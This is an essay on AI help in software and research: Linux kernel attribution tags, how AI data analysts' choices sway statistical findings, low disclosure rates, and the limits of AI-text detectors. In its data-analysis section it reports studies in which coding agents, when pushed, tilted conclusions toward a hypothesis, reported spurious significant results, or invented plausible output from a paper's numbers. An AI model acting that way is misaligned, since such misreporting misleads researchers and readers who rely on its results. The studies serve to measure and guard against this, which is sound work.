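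Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that the developers of Mesa, a graphics project, require contributors to understand any generated code they submit. It also reports that poor AI submissions led the developers of cURL, a data transfer tool, to stop paying people for reporting bugs.

| Project | What the rule asks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Disclose meaningful amounts of tool-generated content | Reviewers' time |
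| LLVM | Check generated code before anyone else reviews it | Reviewers' time |
| Fedora | Take responsibility, and disclose significant unchanged output | Accountability |
| Mesa | Understand generated code | Accountability |
| NetBSD | Get written approval for generated code | Copyright |
| Gentoo | Submit nothing made with AI help | Copyright, quality and ethics |

These concerns apply to different edits. If a model rewrites a thousand lines without changing their behaviour, a project that fears copied code has to worry about all thousand, and reviewers have to read them. The one-line delivery edit barely matters for copyright and takes seconds to read, but its author must answer for the overcharged customers. So even with a perfect test of behaviour, most of these projects would not learn what they want to know.

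### Whose name goes in the commit?

A software project records each accepted change as a commit, with a message that describes the change and names the people involved. This gives code a more detailed history than most manuscripts have. Some coding assistants add their names to this history. Claude Code, for example, has added a co-author line naming Claude to its commits unless the user turned the setting off.

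When a tool automatically adds a co-author line to a commit message, programmers don't have to remember what the tool did. But the line is the same whether the tool wrote a whole function or corrected a comment. It also lists the model as an author, although the model can't answer for the code.

The Linux kernel avoids the second problem by allowing AI to help with code but holding a person responsible for it. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which covers the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI systems from adding this line. It requires a person to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements and take full responsibility for it.

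To disclose AI help, the Linux kernel project introduced an "Assisted-by" tag that names the AI tool and model version. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy shipped with Linux 7.0, and that the developer Sasha Levin had promised to document it without committing to enforce it.

Naming the product in the tag soon caused a dispute. On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complained that the tag gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. He proposed replacing the product name with "LLM", for large language model. Three weeks later, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, circulated the change for comment and noted that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches. By September,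 the documentation specified only "Assisted-by: LLM", plus any specialised analysis tools.

This removed the advertising, but "LLM" doesn't distinguish polishing from contribution any better than "Claude" did. Brauner quotes a developer who suggested adding a note on how much the model had done. The examples ranged from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own. Konstantin Ryabitsev had already taught an assistant to add short labels such as "design, codegen, tests", where "codegen" means the assistant generated code.

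### Does disclosure still matter when most code has AI help?

In October 2026, the kernel's leading maintainers decided to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites figures from the Linux news site LWN for version 7.3, up to its seventh test release. Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes, about 10%, carried the tag. At the maintainers' meeting, Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. The share of patches with AI help may differ, but even if it were only half, nearly four in five of those patches would have lacked the tag.

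Some contributors had not read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Maintainers therefore couldn't assume an untagged patch was human work, nor could they enforce the rule reliably. In a mailing-list exchange about the tag, one developer argued that nobody can prove AI use if a contributor denies it, so the rule penalises honest people. Another replied that dishonest contributors also face a penalty, because maintainers will trust them less, but this happens only if maintainers find out.

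In a July message quoted by Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), Jeff Layton asked what maintainers intended to do with information about AI use. Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, answered that he reviewed a patch differently if a model had helped with it. Laurent Pinchart used the information to decide how urgently to review a patch, but he needed it only when the patch arrived, and not necessarily as a tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag, while Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use.

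Torvalds replied sarcastically to Pinchart that developers should also give up compilers to prove that they understood their programs. He cared whether people understood what they submitted, whatever tools they had used. The comparison works well for accountability, since a programmer has to answer for a faulty program either way. It is weaker for review, because a compiler follows the defined rules of a programming language and the source code remains for others to read. Given a prompt such as "tidy this function", a model chooses among many programs, including one that charges for delivery that should be free.

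By November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the tag. According to Linuxiac, the proposal left the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged, which still ask contributors to be open about where content came from. Slashdot's headline, that maintainers can now submit AI-generated code without declaring it, therefore goes too far. Linux Stans reports that the maintainers suggested using the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, for disclosure. Ryabitsev had recommended this in July 2025, in the discussion of *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025).

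Reviewers see the cover letter, but someone who reads the commit years later may not. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether generated code introduced a fault. This makes it harder to study how reliable AI code is, though a tag that most people ignored was also poor evidence. To fix a particular fault, a developer mainly needs to know which commit caused it, and the history still shows that.

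LPAR also warns that AI-written code could undermine the kernel's licence, the GPL, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. The licence depends on copyright, and the post argues that nobody can claim US copyright in the kernel if nobody can tell which parts AI wrote. This seems too strong, because people keep their rights in what they wrote themselves, and the kernel contains decades of code from before language models existed. The worry is more serious for new files that a model wrote almost entirely. Even for those files, the tag showed only that a model had helped with a commit, not which lines it wrote.

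Thomas Gleixner half-joked at the meeting that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. Like the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark, the tag would give people who worked without AI a reason to say so, without requiring anyone to admit using it. But it would also reward false claims, which maintainers would find just as hard to disprove.

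AI is also taking over some of the reviewing. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that kernel developers have secured a budget for Meta's language models and run several leading models on each patch. If every patch gets this check, maintainers have less need to know which ones to treat with suspicion. A label like Ryabitsev's could still help them, even if every contributor used AI, because a reviewer who learns that a model wrote both the code and the tests knows not to rely much on the tests passing.

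## Where does the line fall in data analysis?

A programmer who tidies a function that calculates delivery charges knows that free delivery should cost nothing, so a test can catch a mistake. An analyst usually has no correct answer to check against, because the study is meant to find it. Two scripts can run without errors and produce different estimates of an effect from the same data, and both can be defensible.

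Little in a data analysis is only polish. Before calculating an average, someone has to decide which records to keep, what to do about missing values and how to measure the outcome. They then choose a statistical model and put the result into words. Any of these decisions can change the conclusion, even one that seems routine.

### Three patients with long absences

Suppose a researcher tests an exercise app for back pain on 20 imaginary patients. Ten use the app, ten get the usual care, and she records how many days each takes to return to work:

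- App: 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 40, 44
- Usual care: 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 40

The app users average 17 days and the others 18. The p-value is about 0.84, which means that if the app made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 84% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is 0.05 or less.

She then asks an assistant to "tidy the dataset". It deletes every value more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the overall average, a common rule for outliers. The cutoff is about 39 days, so the assistant removes two app users and one other patient.

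| Analysis | App | Usual care | App users return sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all 20 patients | 17.0 days | 18.0 days | 1.0 day |
| Mean, three patients removed | 10.8 days | 15.6 days | 4.8 days |
| Median, all 20 patients | 11.5 days | 15.5 days | 4.0 days |

With the three patients removed, p falls below 0.001 and the app appears to work. If the assistant had used a limit of three standard deviations, which is also common, it would have removed nobody.

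The deletion might be right if a clerk had mistyped the three numbers. If the absences were real, the deletion removed two of the patients the app had helped least. But the larger effect isn't simply an error, because the median patient did return four days sooner with the app. An employer adding up lost working days would care about the mean, while a patient wondering what to expect might prefer the median. The researcher asked only for a tidy file, but the assistant's choice largely determined what she found.

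### One dataset, many answers

Many-analysts studies measure how much such choices matter by giving several teams the same data and question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

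In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers coded the decisions each team made, but more than 90% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis*. Much of the unexplained variation may come from small decisions that nobody recorded. Utrecht University's *The same dataset analysed by different researchers* reports that ecologists also found considerable variation when colleagues around the world analysed the same two datasets.

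The organisers of such studies may have picked unusually contentious questions. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by sampling 100 published studies and having at least five people reanalyse a claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. So analysts' choices often change the size of an effect but seldom reverse its direction. Results from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies, and analysts who rated themselves as more expert came no closer to the original results.

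### Which requests can change a result?

Those teams planned whole analyses, while an author may ask an assistant for only one step. Some steps are much safer than others.

| Request | Can it change the result? | Example from the app study |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel a chart | Not the numbers, but perhaps their meaning | "Days off work" becomes "Recovery time", though some patients went back in pain |
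| Fix a script's syntax | Not if the fix is only syntax | Adding a missing bracket is safe, but deleting patients with blank cells may also stop an error message |
| Clean the data | Yes | Three long absences disappear |
| Choose a test | Yes | One compares means, another compares medians |
| Interpret an interaction | Not the numbers, but the claim | "The app works only for younger patients" |

Relabelling and syntax repairs come closest to polishing. The researcher can check a repair by comparing the number of patients before and after it, which would show whether the assistant had dropped any.

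An interaction occurs when an effect depends on something else, as when an app helps younger patients more than older ones. Suppose the app's effect is significant in patients under 50 but not in those over 50. An assistant might write that the app works only for younger patients, but the two effects could be the same size, with too few older patients for a clear result. To claim a difference, the researcher has to test the difference between the two effects. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* found that language models sometimes interpreted statistical results incorrectly and erratically, and that newer, larger versions were not necessarily better, though the models it tested are now old.

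### Giving AI the same analysis repeatedly

Language models can also give different answers to the same request with the same data. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments and test whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompting method and settings ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

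The results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make a model's output most predictable. The models differed in how they handled missing values and how they sorted the records, and the sorting changed which appointments counted as a person's first. The estimated relationship varied in size and direction. In most runs it was not significant, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few runs could have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion.

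Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested 150 Claude Code agents, assistants that write and run code on their own. One question was how trading in a large US stock-market fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading in dollars typically found it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrank by 4.6%. Both measures are valid, and the choice between them explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

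The choice also depended on the product. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 running OpenAI's Codex. A researcher using Codex would almost certainly have reported a decline, and might never have learned that another assistant would probably have reported growth.

### Asking for a significant result

Bertran and colleagues tested how instructions change a model's conclusions by running four models 4,946 times on three datasets, including the red-card data. Some instructions were neutral, some called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and the most extreme told the model to maximise the evidence for it and hide that aim. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under those that called it implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much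 less difference. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the most extreme instructions, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in two of its 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the researchers told it to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 runs, although its estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from three to five.

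Claude Code had mostly changed how it judged the numbers. Half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, but only two did under the new instruction. A colleague who checked only the estimates would have found little wrong. Wording the conclusion is the part of an analysis most like writing, so an author could easily mistake this kind of help for polishing.

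Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, used simulated data with no real effects, where a single test planned in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. When they asked four agents for a compelling finding, the agents reported a significant one 54% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. An analyst would have to try about 15 independent tests to find a false positive as often as Claude did. The request encouraged the agents to search for a result, so these rates don't apply to someone who specifies the test beforehand.

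*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes users who asked an AI agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Others wanted a valid reason to remove a date that kept the result from being significant. These requests occasionally succeeded.

Pressure can also lead an agent to invent results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis. When the researchers' prompt pushed for confirmation, both made up plausible output using numbers from the published paper. Their overall accuracy stayed the same or improved, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

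Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct for an agent's search. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis again. The selection multiplier, λ, is the rate at which it does so when the result looks at least as significant as the original, divided by the rate overall. Then

corrected p = λ × p

For example, if the agent picks the analysis in 60% of the favourable samples but only 30% of all samples, λ is 2, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. The method assumes that the agent's behaviour stays stable and that the researcher didn't revise the prompt after seeing results. It also requires the original prompt and model, which few papers provide.

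### Why the methods section?

By early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, according to a survey that Gunsilius and colleagues cite. Journals often have separate rules for using AI in data analysis. The Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery requires authors to describe, in both the abstract and the methods section, any use of AI to carry out analysis, make tables or figures, or write code. For AI-generated results, they should give the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool and its version. In January 2026, the ICMJE added that editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis.

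Some journals, such as PLOS, let authors leave language help unmentioned, but that exemption doesn't cover how the authors got their results. Readers use the methods section to judge and repeat a study. They can assess a reworded sentence by reading it, but they can't tell that three patients are missing unless the paper reports it. The app researcher would have to report the deletion in the methods section even if she had made it by hand, and she should report the assistant's part in it there too.

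### What a useful record contains

The prompts show what the author was looking for. "Compare the two groups' mean absences" and "find a significant benefit" might produce the same script, but the second should make readers much more cautious. Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should publish their exact prompts as they would code and data. The record should include prompts whose results the author discarded, because readers need to know how many analyses the author tried.

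The model's name and version matter because products behave differently, as the share-counting Codex agents showed. To reproduce a result reliably, readers also need the code and the original data, since the same prompt can produce different scripts even with the same version.

Alizadeh and colleagues showed how much code adds to a description of the methods. They asked agents to reproduce 72 figures from a published paper on immigration. With the paper's original code, the agents' calculations were exact. With only a description of the methods, they reproduced about 1% or fewer exactly, although they got the direction and significance right for 69% to 78%. The immigration paper had not mentioned, for example, how it handled the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in one year's data on household income. An analyst who missed this would have treated people who didn't answer as very rich.

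A checklist of standard choices would help but could miss details like this. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses did not fit their fixed list.

The record should also state what a person checked. The disclosure in *The Granularity Gap* (2026) is a good model because it separates Claude's copy-editing from its work on the analysis scripts. The author says he reviewed all the generated code, and he released scripts that check the paper's numbers against the data. Such checking takes time, and *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that scientists' main delay is shifting from writing code to verifying it.

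Using another AI system to check the analysis may not help much. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which 288 researchers checked whether published findings could be reproduced. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without AI.

For the app study, a few sentences would be enough:

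> We used Claude Opus 5.5 on 3 November 2026 to write the data-cleaning script. The script removed three absences of 40 days or more. We checked these against employers' records, found they were correct and restored them. The supplement contains all prompts, the original data and both versions of the script.

### Doesn't ordinary software make choices too?

A researcher might object that statistical software has always made choices for its users. Many regression programs exclude patients with missing values by default, and papers seldom mention it. Aczel and colleagues list software among the choices that can make results vary. In Alizadeh and colleagues' test, some Codex runs may have failed to match the published figures because their Python routines differed from the original ones in Stata, a statistics package. It seems unfair to demand a full record from someone who used Claude but only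 a version number from someone who used Stata.

But a program's default settings are normally fixed and documented, so readers can look them up if they know the version number. An assistant can choose differently each time, and its choice can depend on what the user hopes to find. For example, it could drop more patients from an analysis because the user wants a significant result, which a regression command would not do.

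The objection that human analysts disclose too little is still right. Gao and Xiao had AI agents test ten published papers from a management journal under alternative analyses. The analytic choices most able to overturn a conclusion were largely missing from the papers' text. Readers need to know about such choices whether a person, a program or a language model made them.

If a script spells out every exclusion and test, it may hardly matter who typed it. But a script shows only the analysis that the author kept. A researcher who tries 15 tests by hand at least knows that she did. If an agent tries them and returns one result, she may not know about the others unless she saves and reads its log.

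## Do authors disclose, and can undisclosed editing be detected?

Few authors disclose AI help. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two studies of medical journals that ask authors about AI when they submit. Authors declared AI use in 3.3% of the more than 105,000 manuscripts that 13 JAMA Network journals received between August 2023 and October 2025. At the BMJ Group's journals, they declared it in 5.7% of about 25,000 manuscripts from 2024.

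Most of the declared use was polishing. At JAMA, 67.7% was for correcting or refining language and 5.5% was for drafting. At the BMJ journals, 87% of the authors who declared using AI had used it to improve their writing. Declarations are becoming more common and had reached about 6% of JAMA submissions by the end of the study.

Researchers probably use AI much more often than they disclose it. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) compares its 5.7% disclosure rate with estimates of 28% to 76% from earlier studies. The comparison is loose, because a researcher who uses AI on one paper in five counts as a user in a survey but has nothing to declare on the other four. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

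In *Nature*'s 2025 survey of about 5,000 researchers, more than 90% accepted using AI to edit or translate one's own paper, while about 65% accepted using it to generate text. But they disagreed about whether authors need to disclose the editing. Some authors may therefore not disclose AI editing because they see it as too ordinary to mention.

### Comparing declarations with detected text

Researchers can also estimate undeclared use by running detection software on papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 of them, including 11.3% of the articles from the final month. Only six of the 195 declared that a model had helped with the text.

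The detector also missed nine of the fifteen articles that declared such help. These may have contained too little AI text to be flagged, because the detector looks for articles that are more than 10% AI-generated. It also flagged up to 2.2% of articles from the months before ChatGPT's release, most likely by mistake.

He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about 0.1%. For early 2025, they estimate that one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. They looked for disclosures in methods sections and acknowledgements, so they would have missed disclosures made only to the editor. Their method also can't distinguish polishing, which many journals exempt, from generated text. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals they studied had one, so a policy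 doesn't seem to have made disclosure much more likely.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a detector to screen manuscripts submitted to its ten journals for AI-generated text. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that the detector flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required disclosure.

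AACR's rule has an exception, though. Enago's summary of the policy, *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, says authors must describe in detail any use of AI to produce new text, unlike its limited use to revise or translate text they wrote themselves. The detector could not tell generation, translation and editing apart, so it is unclear how many of the authors who did not disclose AI use had broken the rule.

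### Why authors say nothing

*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 74% of the more than 2,600 researchers surveyed by Oxford University Press were unclear about what AI use they should declare. Only 36% record their AI use during research, so most of the others would have to reconstruct it from memory. One respondent admitted to making their AI use "undetectable" because they didn't know what to disclose.

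A disclosure can also be hard to write. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that authors find the task demanding and worry about how the statement will frame their use of AI, while publishers treat it as simple reporting. The sentence "We used ChatGPT to edit this paper" could describe fixing four typing errors or replacing nearly every sentence.

In the Oxford survey, 44% of researchers feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) gives some support for this fear. In its 13 experiments, participants trusted people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including professors, analysts and investment funds, less than those that said nothing. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

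This gives authors a reason to gamble. Suppose an author loses *d* units of trust by disclosing and *e* units if someone exposes her, and the chance of exposure is *p*. If she cares only about trust, silence costs her less on average when

p × e < d

If exposure would harm an author twice as much as disclosure, she is better off not disclosing whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a lightly edited paper, that chance is probably far lower. An honest author would disclose anyway and be worse off as a result.

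The penalty for disclosing AI help may be smaller when the AI only polished the text. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people rate essays and stories with and without a note about AI help. Disclosure lowered the average rating, especially when the AI had generated new content. An author who used AI only to correct her grammar therefore has a good reason to say exactly that, because readers of a vague statement may assume the AI did more.

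Even a precise disclosure may not fully protect an author. In *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog The Philosophers' Cocoon, a non-native English speaker who had declared help with grammar and language asked how reviewers would take it. One commenter said that such a note would make them "slightly negatively disposed" towards the paper, and that they would rather read awkward phrasing than text an AI had smoothed. Another, also a non-native speaker, accepted grammar help but was uneasy about polishing, because phrasing and structuring an argument are part of a philosopher's skill. A few anonymous comments can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that some reviewers are uneasy about AI help that journals permit.

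It is harder to tell whether disclosure affects editors' decisions. At JAMA, manuscripts that editors rejected or authors withdrew before review were more likely to include a declaration of AI use than those accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may have penalized disclosure, but Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts containing detected AI text were also rejected more often before review, although few of their authors had declared it. Perhaps weaker papers are more likely to contain AI text, or editors dislike the style whether or not they know its source.

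### How detectors treat edited text

A typical detector is a model trained on examples of human and AI text to estimate which kind a new text resembles. The best ones distinguish wholly human text from wholly AI-generated text very well. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors on such texts.

AI-edited text is harder to detect. Saha and Feizi (*Almost AI, Almost Human*, 2025) built a test set called APT-Eval from 300 human-written texts, including speeches and paper abstracts. They asked five language models to polish each text to different degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", and discarded versions whose meaning seemed to have changed too much. They ran 12 detectors on the remaining versions, about 14,700 in all.

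Every detector flagged minimally polished texts more often than unedited ones. GLTR, for example, flagged 7% of the unedited texts but 41% of those that GPT-4o had polished extremely lightly. When Llama 2, an older model, did similar polishing, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 65%.

Some of these "extremely minor" edits were probably not minor. Only 744 of Llama 2's 1,200 polished texts passed the check on meaning, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's, so Llama 2 seems to have rewritten more than Saha and Feizi requested. But most detectors were also poor at distinguishing minor from major polishing. One flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so it would have been almost no help to a journal that exempted only light edits.

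Saha and Feizi recommended that developers train detectors on polished text as well. Thai and colleagues did this with EditLens, a detector from the company behind Pangram. They had models edit human texts and scored each edited text by how far it was from the original. EditLens learned to predict this score from the edited text alone. One version of EditLens classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and anything in between as edited.

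The table shows how EditLens classified about 6,000 texts in its developers' own tests.

| What the text was | Classified as human | Classified as mixed | Classified as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Mixed | 11.8% | 86.9% | 1.3% |
| AI | 0% | 9.9% | 90.1% |

EditLens never labelled a wholly human text as AI-generated, a large improvement on the older detectors. But a journal that used it to enforce disclosure of all AI editing would still wrongly suspect about one in 17 authors who had used no AI.

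A single score also hides how the editing is distributed. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a newer detector that scores each word and then multiplies two quantities:

S = Q × M

Here S is the overall amount of AI editing, Q is its scope (how much of the text it reached) and M is its intensity. If a model completely rewrote a fifth of a paper, S might be 0.2, with Q at 0.2 and M at 1. If it lightly edited every sentence, S could also be 0.2, with Q at 1 and M at 0.2. An editor might want to check a single rewritten paragraph in the results section but not light corrections throughout. The overall scores from *MixDetect* have a correlation above 0.9 with those from EditLens.

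AI-edited text is hard to recognise partly because it has no uniform style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that standard measures of style can identify AI-generated text more consistently than AI-edited text. Some words can reveal AI editing, though an author who knows this can easily delete them. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" 21 times as often.

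### What a score can't show

Even a perfect version of EditLens would measure only how much of the wording came from a machine. It would probably give the harmless rewrite of the walking paragraph a high score and the three-word edit that changed the findings a score close to zero. The objection that the researcher got from a chatbot and wrote up herself would look human-written, because no detector can identify from the finished text who had the idea.

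*AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a test that *Nature* ran for *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026). *Nature* used Pangram to check an article by Elena Vicario, the research integrity director at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario said that the ideas and first draft were entirely her own, and that she had used AI only to polish the article before people edited it further. An older version of Pangram scored the article 100% AI, and the new Pangram 4 scored it 96%.

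The detector may have been working correctly. Pangram reports that version 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of English texts, and the research group Epoch AI found no false alarms among 495 human-written articles. If the polishing replaced most of Vicario's sentences, the detector classified the wording correctly. But the score is based on how many passages resemble AI text, so it doesn't show that AI contributed 96% of the article.

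*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that lightly edited text can count either as AI text or as human text with assistance. It is therefore unclear what counts as a detection error. If a detector flags 40 of 100 lightly edited essays, a university that bans all AI help would say it missed 60 offenders, while one that permits polishing would say it falsely accused 40 students. The detector's published error rate depends on which definition its developers chose.

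A very low rate of false alarms on human text therefore doesn't protect authors who polish their writing with AI. Suppose a journal exempts AI polishing from disclosure and receives 1,000 manuscripts. Authors wrote 600 without AI, polished 350 with it, and had a model generate 50 without disclosing it. A detector flags none of the unaided manuscripts, 20% of the polished ones and all the generated ones.

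| Manuscripts | Number | Flagged | Broke the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 600 | 0 | No |
| Polished with AI | 350 | 70 | No |
| Generated by AI | 50 | 50 | Yes |

The detector has caught every offender and cleared everyone who didn't use AI, but 70 of the 120 flagged authors did nothing wrong.

### A conference that enforced a copyediting rule

In 2026 the machine learning conference NeurIPS tried to enforce such a rule in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI in their research, but in writing the text they could use it only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and they had to declare how they had used it. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the organisers checked about 970 submissions with Pangram.

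They first tested whether Pangram would flag permitted edits. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-5.5 edit or replace each passage in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the edits they considered permissible, but it flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If Pangram flagged a quarter of permissible edits, it would still have a roughly 6% chance of flagging none of the ten samples of any one kind.

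The organisers then rejected 178 papers and asked for evidence from authors in another 123 cases. A score of 90% or more normally meant rejection without appeal. An author like Vicario, who had drafted every idea herself, might have had her paper rejected this way, although her scores came from other versions of Pangram, and the organisers divided papers into shorter passages, which generally lowered the scores. The organisers acknowledged that careful and careless users of AI often look the same from outside, but thought that reviewers shouldn't have to tell them apart.

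The organisers rejected 22 papers with scores of 50% or more because the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing. An author with a score of 60% who had declared her AI use would generally have stayed in the review process. Authors usually have an incentive to stay silent, but the organisers gave them a reason to disclose if their editing was heavy enough to detect.

Authors who could appeal had to supply their paper's version history, identify a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after the largest edits, and the final paper, and show that the AI had added no substantive content. This is much better evidence than a score because a reader can compare the claims. The history would clear an honest author who had saved her drafts, but one who had overwritten them would struggle to prove her case. Version history would also miss any ideas that came from a chatbot before the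 first saved draft.

### Should journals stop asking?

If few authors disclose AI use and nobody can reliably identify those who don't, journals might do better to drop the disclosure requirement. The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) doesn't require AI disclosures, and its editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz, defended this in a 2026 editorial. The policy seems to have changed, because ACC's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) described JACC as requiring authors to disclose AI use in writing.

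According to Turner's summary in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (2026), Krumholz holds that authors remain responsible for whatever they publish and should still use the methods section to describe any AI used to conduct the research. So at JACC, the researcher whose assistant deleted three patients' data would have to report it, but one whose assistant rewrote the discussion would not.

Turner agrees, and argues that a disclosure doesn't help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions. Reviewers have to do that anyway, since people also misspecify models and cite the wrong papers. He says the rule burdens honest authors, since dishonest ones leave the box unticked. Declaring AI help makes an author look suspicious, but denying it may make them look like a liar. Turner also expects the rules to seem dated eventually, as a 1990s note about using a spellchecker would now, because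 readers will learn very little from a "yes" once nearly everyone uses AI.

Turner still requires disclosures from his own students because he wants to know what they practised. But he says he can't tell from even an accurate disclosure whether they learned anything, and he is increasingly unsure of its value.

In *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, the international lawyer D'Aspremont (2026) complains that scholars now read manuscripts through a "single anxious lens", looking for signs of AI. He thinks this suspicion protects the myth that authors work alone, when writing has always depended on other people and on tools. He considers AI's environmental impact and the concentration of wealth behind it much better reasons for concern.

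He is right that few authors ever worked alone, but journals can accept this and still want to know who or what helped. The ICMJE, for example, asks authors to acknowledge human editors and proofreaders without implying any wrongdoing. His argument does more to show that AI help needn't be shameful than that authors needn't mention it.

Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, argues for disclosure at JMIR Publications, a publisher of health research journals. She compares it to declaring funding or a conflict of interest. If authors say what a tool did, where they used it and who checked the results, reviewers can decide where to focus their limited time. She advises authors to disclose when in doubt, partly because an omission is harder to explain if it is discovered later.

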